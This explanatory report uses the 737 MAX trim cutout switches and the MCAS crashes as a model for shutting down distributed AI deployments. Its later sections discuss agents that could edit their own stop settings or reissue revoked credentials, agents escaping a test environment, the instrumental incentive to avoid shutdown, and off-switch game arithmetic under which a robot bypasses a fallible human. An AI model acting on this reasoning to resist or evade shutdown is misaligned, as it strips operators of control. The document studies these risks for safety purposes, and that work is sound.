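# Hardware cutout switches and the shutdown of distributed AI deployments

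## What has to be stopped: an aircraft's trim motor and a running AI deployment

An interrupt is any means by which people halt a running system from outside it. Many machines have a simple one, a switch that cuts power to a motor. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner has two such switches in the cockpit, which disconnect the electric motor that tilts the horizontal tail. The switches became widely known after crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. On both flights, software acting on a false sensor reading had repeatedly run the motor to push the nose down.

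Operators of AI systems sometimes need to stop them too. An AI deployment is a trained model in service and the programs that act on its outputs. Its parts run on many machines, often with several owners, and large services automatically replace parts that fail. How useful the aircraft's switches are as a model for stopping a deployment depends on how the two systems are built.

### The tail and its motor

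Two kinds of surface at the tail control whether a 737's nose points up or down. The horizontal stabilizer is a small wing that pivots as a whole, and the elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevators from moment to moment by pulling or pushing the control column. The angle of the stabilizer, called the stabilizer trim, sets the aircraft's underlying tendency to pitch up or down. When the trim is right, the aircraft holds its attitude with no pressure on the column. Otherwise, the pilot has to hold the column against a steady force, and if the stabilizer is too far from the correct angle, the elevators cannot compensate.

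The stabilizer travels through about 17 degrees. A scale on the cockpit's center pedestal shows its position in one-degree units, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. At 0 units the front edge of the stabilizer is as high as it goes, which lifts the tail and lowers the nose. At 4 units the stabilizer is level with the fuselage. Before takeoff the crew set the trim to suit the aircraft's center of gravity.

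A single electric motor moves the stabilizer. Pilots run it with thumb switches on their control wheels, and the flight computers run it through a separate automatic circuit. The thumb switches override the automatic commands. Pilots can also move the stabilizer without the motor by hand-turning the trim wheel on either side of the pedestal. These wheels spin whenever the stabilizer moves, so the crew can see and hear when the motor is running.

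### What MCAS was for

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the flight computers that used this motor. Boeing added it because of the 737 MAX's new engines, which were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat higher and farther forward (US Federal Aviation Administration [FAA], 2020). In a few unusual conditions, such as the approach to a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. A pilot pulling the nose up toward a stall is supposed to feel growing resistance. MCAS supplied it by trimming the stabilizer nose-down, so that the pilot had to pull harder.

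Boeing first designed the software for steep, tightening turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, where the stabilizer must move farther to have the same effect. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, described this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. The review's chairman asked whether poor communication was part of the reason the consequences went unexamined.

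MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. It was triggered by the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aircraft. If this angle is too high, the wing stalls. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the forward fuselage, that swing to line up with the airflow. Each vane sends its readings to one of two flight computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and in the original design it used only the vane on its own side.

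When the measured angle passed a threshold that depended on airspeed, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees, so a full command lasted about nine seconds. The thumb switches moved the stabilizer back more slowly, because they run the motor at a lower rate when the flaps are up. On earlier 737s, a protection blocks electric nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back on the column. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing had to disable that protection while MCAS was active.

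### Why one false reading set it off repeatedly

In the maneuvers Boeing had in mind, MCAS returned the stabilizer to its earlier position once the pilot eased off and the angle of attack fell. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the thumb switches. Releasing the switches reset the software, and MCAS issued a new nose-down command if the measured angle was still high five seconds later. The designers assumed that a crew who used the switches would trim the aircraft back to neutral.

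A vane that reads falsely high breaks this arrangement, because the measured angle stays high whatever the aircraft does. Sumwalt (2019), chairman of the US accident investigation board, confirmed in his Senate testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, that erroneous angle-of-attack readings had activated MCAS on both accident flights. Under such a reading, the pilot's own correction triggered the next command. The FAA found that electric trim "of any duration" reset the software, so a brief press of the thumb switch reset it just as a full correction did.

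The commands could also add up, because each one moved the stabilizer by a set increment regardless of its current position. Starting from 4 units at low speed, two full commands with only a touch of the trim switch between them could drive the stabilizer to its nose-down limit. Boeing's later redesign addressed each of these faults. The software now compares both vanes and disables MCAS if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also allows only one activation per episode and stops moving the stabilizer while the elevators can still compensate.

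### One request through an AI deployment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, gives a routine example that can introduce the parts of an AI deployment: a contractor asks a company's chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney. The example does not specify who runs which machine, so the ordinary arrangement described below is an assumption.

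The contractor's message first reaches an agent program on a server that the employer rents. An agent program is ordinary software that calls a model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. Reid and colleagues divide it into a "harness", which runs this cycle, and a "scaffold", which connects it to tools. The model runs elsewhere, so the agent program sends the message, its standing instructions and a list of available tools to the model company's API, an interface through which one program uses another over a network. It also sends a credential, in this case a secret key that identifies the employer as a paying customer.

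At the model company, the contractor's request goes to a running copy of the model. Training produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, and running them to produce an output is called inference. A large model's weights do not fit in the memory of one processor, so the company spreads them over several that work together as one running copy. It runs many copies at once. Any of them can answer the request, and the next step of the same task may go to a different copy.

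The copies can also be spread across several companies' buildings. The AI company Anthropic offered its Claude models through its own API and the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, on three families of chips, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, its 2025 account of faults in its service. OpenAI reported in December 2024 that it operated hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines managed together, around the world.

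The model returns text, which here might be a request to search the web for the conference dates, written in a format the agent program can read. Such a request is called a tool call. The agent program runs the search and sends the result to the API, and the model's next output depends on that result. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Because the model produces only text, other programs carry out every search, payment and file deletion.

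Most useful tools need credentials, for example to open the contractor's calendar or charge the company's card. Deployments keep these credentials in different places. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents for customers. The service used to keep credentials where model-written code runs, so an attacker who tricked the model into revealing them could start new sessions without the original restrictions and delegate work to those sessions. Anthropic now keeps such credentials in a separate vault, and an intermediary program fetches them when a tool call needs them.

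In the Sydney example, the chatbot fills in a form and passes it to a second agent that specializes in bookings. An agent program can also start sub-agents that work on parts of a task in parallel, as commercial coding tools already do. Each sub-agent has its own record of the task and needs its own permissions. Reid and colleagues advise that these should generally be a subset of the first agent's permissions, but warn that agents tend to treat a request from another agent as already approved.

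If the airline has its own agent to take the booking, the chain extends beyond the employer's control. The employer can set whatever rules it likes for links between its own agents, but a link to another company's agent depends on a contract or a platform's terms, and a link to an unknown agent on the open web may have no rules at all. Such chains were not yet typical in mid-2026. In their consultations with industry, Reid and colleagues found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. Even inside one company, shutting down the chatbot after it has handed over the form does not withdraw the form, and the booking agent can finish the purchase alone.

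### Why the service survives the loss of any machine

In a service with thousands of machines, hardware fails routinely, and operators regularly take machines down for maintenance. Customers expect not to notice, so engineers build the service to keep working when any single machine stops, mainly by running spare copies, restarting whatever fails and repeating unanswered requests.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, shows how the first two work. OpenAI's clusters run on it. An operator records how many identical copies, or replicas, of a program should run and provides a template for making them. Control software repeatedly checks how many are running and creates or deletes replicas to match the recorded number. If the operator has specified three and someone kills one, the software starts another. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* documentation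 states that the software replaces replicas that are "deleted or terminated for any reason", and it recommends the mechanism even for a program that needs only one replica.

Other layers do similar work. According to the Kubernetes page on self-healing, software on each machine restarts failed programs in place. When a whole machine is lost, the system moves its work to another and can reattach the same storage there. It also routes traffic away from failed replicas to healthy ones. The page warns that restarts don't fix faults within the application, which someone has to fix separately. None of these mechanisms checks whether a program is doing harm, so one that does damage while running normally will count as healthy.

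Like MCAS, the replica controller repeats its action if a person undoes the effect but leaves the triggering condition in place. The aircraft software checked whether the measured angle was above a threshold, and a pilot's correction did not change that measurement. The replica controller checks whether the number of replicas is below its target, and killing a replica puts it below.

Agent programs add another kind of persistence, because losing a long task wastes the work already done. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an earlier design in which the agent ran inside a single container, an isolated environment on a shared machine, and "when the container dies, the run dies with it". This was a nuisance for customers, but it meant that destroying one container reliably ended the task. In the newer design the paper describes, a log outside the container records every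 step. If the agent program crashes, another one starts, reads the log and continues from the last entry. If the container where the code runs disappears, the agent program reports this to the model as a failed tool call, and the service can supply a new container if the model's next output calls for another attempt. The software therefore cannot distinguish an engineer destroying the container to stop the agent from an ordinary fault.

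An operator with the right access can shut all of this down by setting the recorded number of replicas to zero, or by deleting the record and its replicas together. The control software then carries out the shutdown. However, one deletion option removes the record but leaves the replicas running with nothing managing them. In most installations a higher-level record also manages the lower one, so the change lasts only if it is made at the higher level. Within one company, operators who know the system can manage these problems.

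One company can switch off a great deal at once, even by accident. OpenAI reported that on December 11, 2024, an internal change to its monitoring software, which engineers were rolling out across the fleet, degraded or disabled all of its services for more than four hours. Replicas protect against the loss of machines but offer little protection against a bad change that reaches all the machines together, so even a widely distributed service can have points where one change affects every machine. However, whoever runs that part of the system controls those points. The contractor's request passed through parts controlled by the employer, the model company and possibly an airline, and none of them could have stopped all the others.

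On the 737 MAX, every electric command to the stabilizer, whether from a pilot or a computer, went through one motor, and the crew could cut power to that motor from their seats. What would serve the same purpose for an AI deployment that runs in many places at once?

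## How the 737 MAX cutout switches worked on three flights

The two cutout switches sit side by side on the center pedestal, just behind the thrust levers. Moving either one to CUTOUT cuts power to the trim motor. Three crews faced the same MCAS fault within five months. The crew of Lion Air flight 043 used the switches and landed safely. The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610, never used the switches and crashed. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them, later restored power and also crashed.

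### What the switches disconnect

Each control wheel has two thumb switches. One closes a relay that arms the motor and the other sets the motor's direction, so the motor turns only if the pilot moves both. The cutout switches control the power that both the pilots' circuit and the computers' automatic circuit depend on. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash, "neither main electric trim nor automatic trim can move the stabilizer" when either cutout switch is in CUTOUT.

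After a crew had cut the power, MCAS kept running and sending nose-down commands to the unpowered motor. Investigators used those commands to work out when the switches had moved. According to the Ethiopian accident bureau's final report, EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the flight recorder has no channel for the position of the switches, but it logs every trim command from the computers. If it shows a command while the stabilizer stays still, at least one switch must be in CUTOUT.

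A crew that cuts power to the trim motor can still control pitch in two ways. The column moves the elevators with hydraulic help, and the trim wheels move the stabilizer through cables. Each wheel has a fold-out handle for cranking, and about 15 turns move the stabilizer by one unit. The crew loses the use of the thumb switches and the autopilot. The autopilot disconnects when either cutout switch moves to CUTOUT and will not engage again until both are back at NORMAL.

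The cutout switches also don't fix the sensor fault. A falsely high angle of attack sets off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings on that side of the cockpit. It can also trigger elevator feel shift, a device that roughly doubles the force a pilot needs to pull the column back near a stall. Both Lion Air crews saw a warning light that, according to KNKT, comes on when this device has run for more than 30 seconds. They were probably pulling against extra resistance that the cutout switches could not remove.

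Boeing changed what the cutout switches do when it moved from the 737 NG to the MAX. On the NG, the switch labeled MAIN ELEC disconnected the pilots' thumb switches from the trim motor, and the one labeled AUTO PILOT disconnected the computers. On the MAX, the labels became PRI and B/U, for primary and backup, and either switch disconnects both. MCAS used the automatic circuit, so with the NG's switches a crew could have disconnected it and still used the motor to reverse its trim inputs. However, Boeing told pilots in its checklist to move both switches, and a crew that did so would have lost electric trim on an NG too.

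The control column has an older interrupt that blocks electric trim opposing the pilot's pull or push, but it did not stop MCAS. Boeing had modified the switching module on the first officer's side so that it did not respond to a backward pull while MCAS was active. KNKT and EAIB both describe this change and confirm that the cutout switches still removed power from the motor whatever MCAS commanded. After the first crash, the FAA therefore directed crews with this fault to use the cutout switches.

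Pilots could also stop an MCAS command with the thumb switches, but only until the software reset. Grasping the trim wheel would hold the stabilizer still for as long as someone held on. Only the cutout switches kept the motor stopped while the pilots did something else.

### Lion Air 043: cut out, restored and cut out again

Flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 14:20 UTC on October 28, 2018. Engineers had just replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack vane, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started at liftoff and continued until landing, about 96 minutes later.

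The captain compared the instruments, found his own display wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose display was right. An off-duty pilot qualified on the MAX, who was riding in the cockpit, warned that the aircraft was descending. The captain told the first officer to raise the nose and correct the trim. Each time the first officer released the thumb switches, the stabilizer moved nose-down again within seconds. After the third time, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

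The captain took this for a runaway stabilizer, the pilots' term for trim that moves without a command. Pilots memorize the first steps of the checklist for it, which include using the cutout switches. The recorder shows that all electric trimming stopped at 14:28:08. A few minutes later the captain moved the switches back to NORMAL. The nose-down trimming returned almost immediately, so he cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. They landed at 15:56, 88 minutes after the first cutout.

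Restoring the power tested whether the fault had gone, and this crew was high enough to take that risk. According to the flight recorder, they first cut the electric trim at about 10,000 feet and briefly restored it at about 17,000 feet. They could also turn the trim wheel by hand when they needed to, and KNKT found that they could fly the aircraft normally with manual trim.

The crew left little record of what had worked. The captain logged the warnings about airspeed, altitude and the feel system, but not the stick shaker, the runaway stabilizer or the use of the switches. The flight recorder shows that someone returned the switches to NORMAL after landing. KNKT remarks that an engineer who found them in CUTOUT would have had another clue. The engineer in Jakarta worked from the logged warnings, flushed the lines that feed the airspeed and altitude sensors, and released the aircraft.

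The crew also lacked a cockpit message that would have pointed to the vane. The MAX was supposed to display an alert when its two vanes disagreed, but Boeing's software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had bought the indicator, but Lion Air had not. The captain sent the airline a safety report saying that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

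### Lion Air 610: the same fault without the switches

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. local time, or 23:20 UTC. The stick shaker again started at liftoff. MCAS first acted a few seconds after the crew retracted the flaps, and the captain stopped it with the thumb switches. He then called for a small amount of flap, which kept MCAS from acting because it ran only with the flaps retracted. MCAS resumed when the flaps came up again at about 23:25 UTC.

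Over the next six and a half minutes the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. For most of that time the captain brought the trim back above 5 units after each command, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. The thumb switches interrupted the automatic trim, but he had to use them again every few seconds while also flying and handling the radio.

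At 23:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not say that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim, and the first officer, who had been busy with a checklist, did not know. A few seconds later MCAS ran for eight seconds and lowered the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer's correction raised it only to 3.6. His later inputs were also too short to cancel MCAS's nose-down commands, so the trim kept falling. The pull on the column rose to 103 pounds, but the aircraft still descended. The trim was near zero when the recording ended at 23:31:54.

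KNKT's simulator sessions that December reproduced both outcomes. In one exercise the crew applied the runaway stabilizer checklist and solved the problem. In another they pressed the trim switches only briefly, as on the accident flight, and could not hold altitude by pulling on the column. One participant called the column "too heavy" after two full MCAS commands.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice unintended trim from the spinning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and that they would treat continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer. In the simulator sessions behind the assessment, pilots countered single MCAS activations with the elevators alone. The cutout switches were available, but the assessment did not depend on pilots using them.

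On flight 610 the symptoms did not match the runaway checklist, which described uncommanded movement that continues. MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to nine seconds, stopped when the pilot pressed the thumb switches, and then paused. Pilots were also used to seeing the trim wheel turn, because an older function, the speed trim system, often moves the stabilizer during takeoff and climb when a pilot is flying by hand. In the simulator, investigators found that MCAS looked much like speed trim with the flaps down and ran at the same rate. Even the captain of flight 043, who had dealt with the fault correctly, blamed speed trim in his report.

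The crew had no other explanation because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. An experienced 737 pilot might have expected pulling on the column to stop nose-down trim, as it did in every other case. The captain of flight 043 had talked with an engineer about the new vane before takeoff, but this crew did not discuss the previous flight's problems before departure.

Other warnings took up much of the crew's attention. The displays showed disagreements in airspeed and altitude, so the captain asked for the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not perform them. He began reading the checklist aloud three minutes and 43 seconds after the first request, just as MCAS was starting again. One step required the aircraft to be in trim and stable before the pilots compared their airspeeds, but MCAS kept it out of trim and unstable. After the crew reported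 a flight control problem, air traffic control gave them eight heading changes. They never declared an emergency, which would have given them priority.

KNKT also identified weaknesses in the crew's performance. The first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with aircraft handling and with finding the right checklist, and the two pilots did not tell each other what they were learning. But because of the design, they had to diagnose a repeating trim fault from misleading signs and choose the one switch that would stop it while several other checklists seemed to apply.

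### Ethiopian 302: cut out, but out of trim

Pilots had better instructions by the time of the second crash. In November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin and the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, though neither document named MCAS. Crews were to follow the runaway stabilizer checklist if they encountered repeated nose-down trim along with a false angle-of-attack reading. A note added that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the cutout switches.

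Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on the morning of March 10, 2019. Shortly after liftoff, the reading from its left vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane read about 15. The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, and it stayed on for 32 seconds. MCAS became active after the autopilot disconnected and the flaps finished retracting. EAIB's reconstruction gives the following sequence, with airspeeds from the right-hand instruments, which the false reading did not affect.

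| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer trim (units) | Pull on column (pounds) | Airspeed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:39:56 | Autopilot disconnects | 4.6 | increasing | – |
| 05:40:00–05:40:09 | First MCAS command | 4.6 to 2.1 | about 90 at the end | 267 at the start |
| 05:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | 2.3 | – | – |
| 05:40:22 | Second MCAS command begins | falling from 2.3 | – | – |
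| 05:40:28–05:40:37 | Pilots trim nose-up for nine seconds | back to 2.3 | – | – |
| about 05:40:38 | Switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 | – | 332 |
| 05:40:43 | Third MCAS command | no movement | 80 to 110 from here on | – |
| 05:41:47–05:41:56 | First officer tries manual trim | little change | 80 to 110 | about 340 |
| about 05:43:11 | Electric trim back on | 2.3 | average of 94 since cutout | 367 |
| 05:43:21–05:43:26 | Fourth MCAS command | 2.3 to 1.0 | 100, falling to 78 | – |
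| about 05:43:44 | Recording ends | – | see below | 500 |

The first officer twice suggested cutting out the trim, the captain agreed, and they moved the switches to cutout about 38 seconds after the first MCAS command began. Five seconds later, MCAS sent its third command and the stabilizer did not respond.

However, the switches had frozen the stabilizer at 2.3 units, far below the 4.6 where the autopilot had left it. The aircraft was about 1,500 feet above the airfield. It climbed when both pilots pulled on the control columns, and its nose dropped when only one did. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. US and Indonesian design rules allow 75 pounds for a short pull with two hands and 10 pounds for a long one.

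The aircraft was also gaining speed. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust for most of the flight. The automatic throttle should have moved to its climb setting, but the false reading had left it without valid commands, and the crew received no explicit alert about this. At 05:41:21 the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, and a warning clacker sounded until the end of the flight.

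The captain then asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it manually. AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance*, which drew on the preliminary report, called it unclear whether he meant the trim wheel or the disabled thumb switches. The transcript that EAIB later published makes the wheel much more likely. Two seconds after the offer, it notes a click like the sound of the wheel's handle folding out, and five seconds later the first officer reported that it was not working. AVweb also noted that the trim had drifted from 2.3 to 2.1 units after the cutout, for no known reason.

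At 05:43:08 the captain said, "Put them up", and the voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cutout switches returning to NORMAL. He then asked for the autopilot, which cannot engage while the trim is cut out. That suggests one reason for restoring the power. But the autopilot also needs less than five pounds of force on the column to engage, and it did not engage while the pilots were pulling with many times that.

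With the power back, the pilots made two short nose-up inputs with the thumb switches. About five seconds after the second, MCAS ran for the last time and moved the stabilizer to 1.0 unit. Within 3.5 seconds the nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it. The pilots pulled harder, but the dive steepened. EAIB's summary gives their maximum force as 110 pounds, while its detailed history gives 180. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after the last MCAS command began, with the aircraft descending at more than 33,000 feet per minute. All 157 people on board died.

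### Why the trim wheel would not turn

A long screw holds the front of the stabilizer in place, and the trim wheel turns that screw through cables. When MCAS trimmed nose-down, it raised the stabilizer's front edge. The pilots pulled the column back in response, which tilted the elevators upward so that the air pushed the back of the tail down. Because the elevators are behind the stabilizer's pivot, this load also pushed the front edge upward, the same direction MCAS had moved it. To correct the trim, the wheel had to pull the front edge down against this load.

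In simplified form, the load from the elevators is

*M* ≈ *k* × ½*ρV*² × *δ*

where *M* is the turning effect on the stabilizer, *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* is the airspeed, *δ* is how far the elevators are deflected, and *k* depends on the shape of the tail. A larger trim error calls for more elevator, which raises *δ*. Speed counts more heavily because it is squared. For the same elevator angle and air density, the load at 340 knots is about 2.4 times the load at 220. Friction in the screw also grows with the load, which makes the wheel harder still to turn.

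Ethiopian investigators used a simulator and a test rig to measure how hard the trim wheel was to turn, for an interim report published a year after the crash (AIB 2020). They graded the wheel from "moves with some difficulty" to "not movable". A passage posted on a pilots' forum as *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* applies the results to flight 302. With the trim at about 2.5 units, a pilot could barely move the wheel even at 220 knots, and did not complete one turn. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that above that speed, with a trim error of 2.5 degrees or more, the wheel did not move at all. Flight 302 had a trim error of roughly that size and was flying at about 340 knots. Returning the stabilizer to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns of the wheel.

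The pilots could have made the trim wheel easier to turn by pulling less on the column, but the nose would then have dropped. Boeing manuals for early 737s described a workaround in which the crew let the nose fall, cranked quickly while the load was low, then pulled up and repeated the cycle, losing height each time. Flight 302 was never much more than 6,000 feet above the airfield, and its nose dropped whenever one pilot stopped pulling, as the first officer presumably had to do to crank.

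### The dispute over flight 302

Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the probable cause. They concluded that its repeated nose-down commands, triggered by a false reading, put the aircraft into a dive from which the crew could not recover. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in the investigation, agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected to the omission of the crew's actions. It argued that the pilots could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. In its view, they should have used electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before cutting out the trim, and reduced thrust to control their speed. It also faulted the airline for not preparing its crews to follow the November instructions.

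The recorded figures support the NTSB's account of the mechanics. At its usual rate, the second MCAS command would have taken the trim from 2.3 units to about 0.4. The pilots' nine seconds of nose-up trim brought it back to 2.3, or about 0.2 units per second. Another 11 or 12 seconds at that rate would have returned it to 4.6, and MCAS could not have interfered while they held the trim switches. The motor may still have been strong enough to move the trim at the end of the flight. If AVweb's figure of 2.1 units still held when the power came back, the two short inputs raised the trim by about 0.2 units at a speed where the manual trim wheel had been stuck. A longer press might have continued the recovery.

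It is harder to say that the crew should have known to trim electrically before moving the switches, because the instruction was only a note that electric trim could be used, with no warning that the wheel might jam if they skipped that step. Once the first officer had identified a runaway, the obvious thing to do was to move the switches promptly, but this cut off the motor they needed. The Air Current's *vestigal design issue clouds 737 max crash investigations* observed that the pilots, at least initially, followed Boeing's advice by cutting out the electric trim and trying to correct the trim by hand.

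The case for examining the crew's performance is still strong. The first officer had 361 flight hours, and the captain had more than 8,000 but only 103 on the MAX. They left the thrust high, repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was running, and did not hold the nose-up trim long enough before or after the cutout. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the final report passed over these human factors, although some of those involved thought they mattered even more than the design. The NTSB and the French investigation bureau, which read out the recorders, said the Ethiopian investigators had ignored or suppressed some of the data.

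The two sides also disagreed about why the vane failed. The NTSB blamed an impact with a foreign object, probably a bird. EAIB thought an electrical fault was more likely, and its searchers found neither bird remains nor the vane beside the runway.

Both positions can be right about MCAS. The NTSB had itself concluded in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment overlooked how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. A particular pilot response might still have saved the aircraft, even if the designers were wrong to count on it. The Ethiopian report is weaker because it leaves that possibility largely unexplored.

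The dispute also bears on a common defense of the switches, that they worked once pilots used them. They stopped the motor all three times, twice on flight 043 and once on flight 302, but they saved only flight 043. They did not reverse the movement the motor had already made, and they disabled the easiest way to reverse it, leaving the crews to do so by hand, which only the crew of flight 043 could do. On both flights, the false reading was still present when power returned, and MCAS resumed.

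### The redesign

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. The most important changes made the cutout switches less necessary. The revised software keeps MCAS from moving the stabilizer when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagree by more than a set amount. The vanes on all three flights disagreed by far more than that, so MCAS would not have moved the stabilizer on any of them. A new monitor compares the trim commands of the two flight computers and shuts off erroneous ones, so a safe landing after such a failure does not depend on how fast the pilots react.

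Boeing also made the vane alert work on every MAX and separated some of the wiring to the trim motor, because a short circuit there could have moved the stabilizer without a command. The cutout switches still work as they did on the accident flights.

The FAA revised the procedure for using the cutout switches. The runaway checklist now covers trim that moves inappropriately for the flight conditions, as well as trim that moves continuously. Under the checklist, the crew disengages the automatic throttle, controls the airspeed and uses electric trim to reduce the force on the column before moving the switches to CUTOUT. The checklist then says that both pilots may turn the trim wheel together and that slowing down makes it easier to turn. Before flying the MAX again, pilots had to practice handling a runaway in a simulator and correcting the trim by hand.

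## Whether the system can work against its own switch

MCAS could not work against the cutout switches. It kept issuing commands after a crew cut the power, but it had no model of the switches and no output that could reach them. It bypassed the control column interrupt only because Boeing had modified that interrupt.

Unlike MCAS, an AI agent may have both information about its own shutdown and the means to prevent it. Language models train on text about servers, passwords and shutdown procedures, so their output can take a coming shutdown into account, and an agent program may have enough access to act on that output. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives the contrasting example of MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. MuZero has neither the information nor the means, so whether it stops depends only on the people who run it. When a system has both, whether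 it stops can also depend on its goal. In this literature, words such as "goal" and "prefer" describe how an agent behaves and don't imply feelings.

### Why most goals favor staying on

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument with a robot that fetches coffee: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The robot doesn't need a survival instinct to work against its switch. A program that ranks plans by their chance of delivering coffee will favor one that keeps the switch from working, if such a plan is available, because a robot switched off halfway delivers no coffee.

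The argument carries over to most other goals, because shutdown rules out nearly everything a goal could favor. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten outcomes, one of which is being off. If its goal assigns values to the ten at random, being off ranks highest only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues proved a far more general result in 2021. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid permanent shutdown.

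*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes how much follows from this. Avoiding shutdown is much less extreme than pursuing a goal to the point of catastrophe, and feasible technical measures might remove the threat. Counting possible goals also tells us little about any particular agent, because developers do not pick goals at random and can train a model to accept shutdown. The theorem is a good reason to look for the incentive in a given agent, but only experiments can show whether the agent has it.

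### Asking the system to stop and cutting it off

A cooperative stop is an instruction to the model to end the task, and it works only if the model's next output complies. An external stop, such as a cutout switch, removes something the agent program needs, like a credential, a network connection or the machine it runs on, so it does not depend on the model's output.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people interrupt dangerous systems, explains why external stops can work on agents. Since a model produces only text, output that would resist a shutdown does nothing until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so whatever the model produces, an operator can halt the program by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

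The weak point is what the program has permission to do. If an operator revokes an agent's key but the agent program is allowed to issue new ones, the model's next output can request a new key, and the program will supply it without any part of the system malfunctioning. Some agents do have permissions this broad. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week live laboratory study in which twenty researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights on their machines. A stop setting stored in such a workspace would in practice be a cooperative stop, because the agent could edit it.

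A stop is external only if no program acting on the model's output can change it. Perez concludes that stopping an agent has to depend on controls it "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent". It can be hard to establish in advance that a control meets this standard, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when its agents got out of a test environment.

Cooperative stops are still useful. A model that receives a stop instruction can have its program finish a database update or record where it left off. An external stop may leave the work half done, much as the cutout switches left flight 302's stabilizer out of position. When there is time, an operator can first instruct the system to stop, then cut it off if it doesn't comply.

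### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent does better by leaving its switch alone. In the model, a robot is considering an action that affects a person. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do as well as possible for the person but is uncertain how much the action is worth to them.

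Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A person who never errs allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The extra 4 comes from the harm that the person prevents. If the person makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, they block some good actions and allow some bad ones, and deferring is worth

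0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot does better by bypassing the person.

With these payoffs, a robot does better by deferring than by acting at once only if the person errs less often than the action turns out to be bad, so a robot that is 99% sure its action is good will bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and that it strictly gains if the action might be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has an incentive to defer only if the person never errs. The researchers therefore recommend building agents that remain uncertain about their objectives.

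A system is sometimes right to bypass the person who could switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. But a system acts on its own estimates, and one that overestimates its own judgment or underestimates its operator's will bypass a person who was right.

The result also depends on the robot sharing the person's interests. If it pursues something else, it can't learn anything about the value of its action from the person's decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that even an agent that shares the interests of a rational person may do better by avoiding the switch when each side has information the other lacks. For example, an agent might know from a log that deleting a file is harmless, while a careful operator who sees only the deletion would stop the agent.

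### What the shutdown theorems prove

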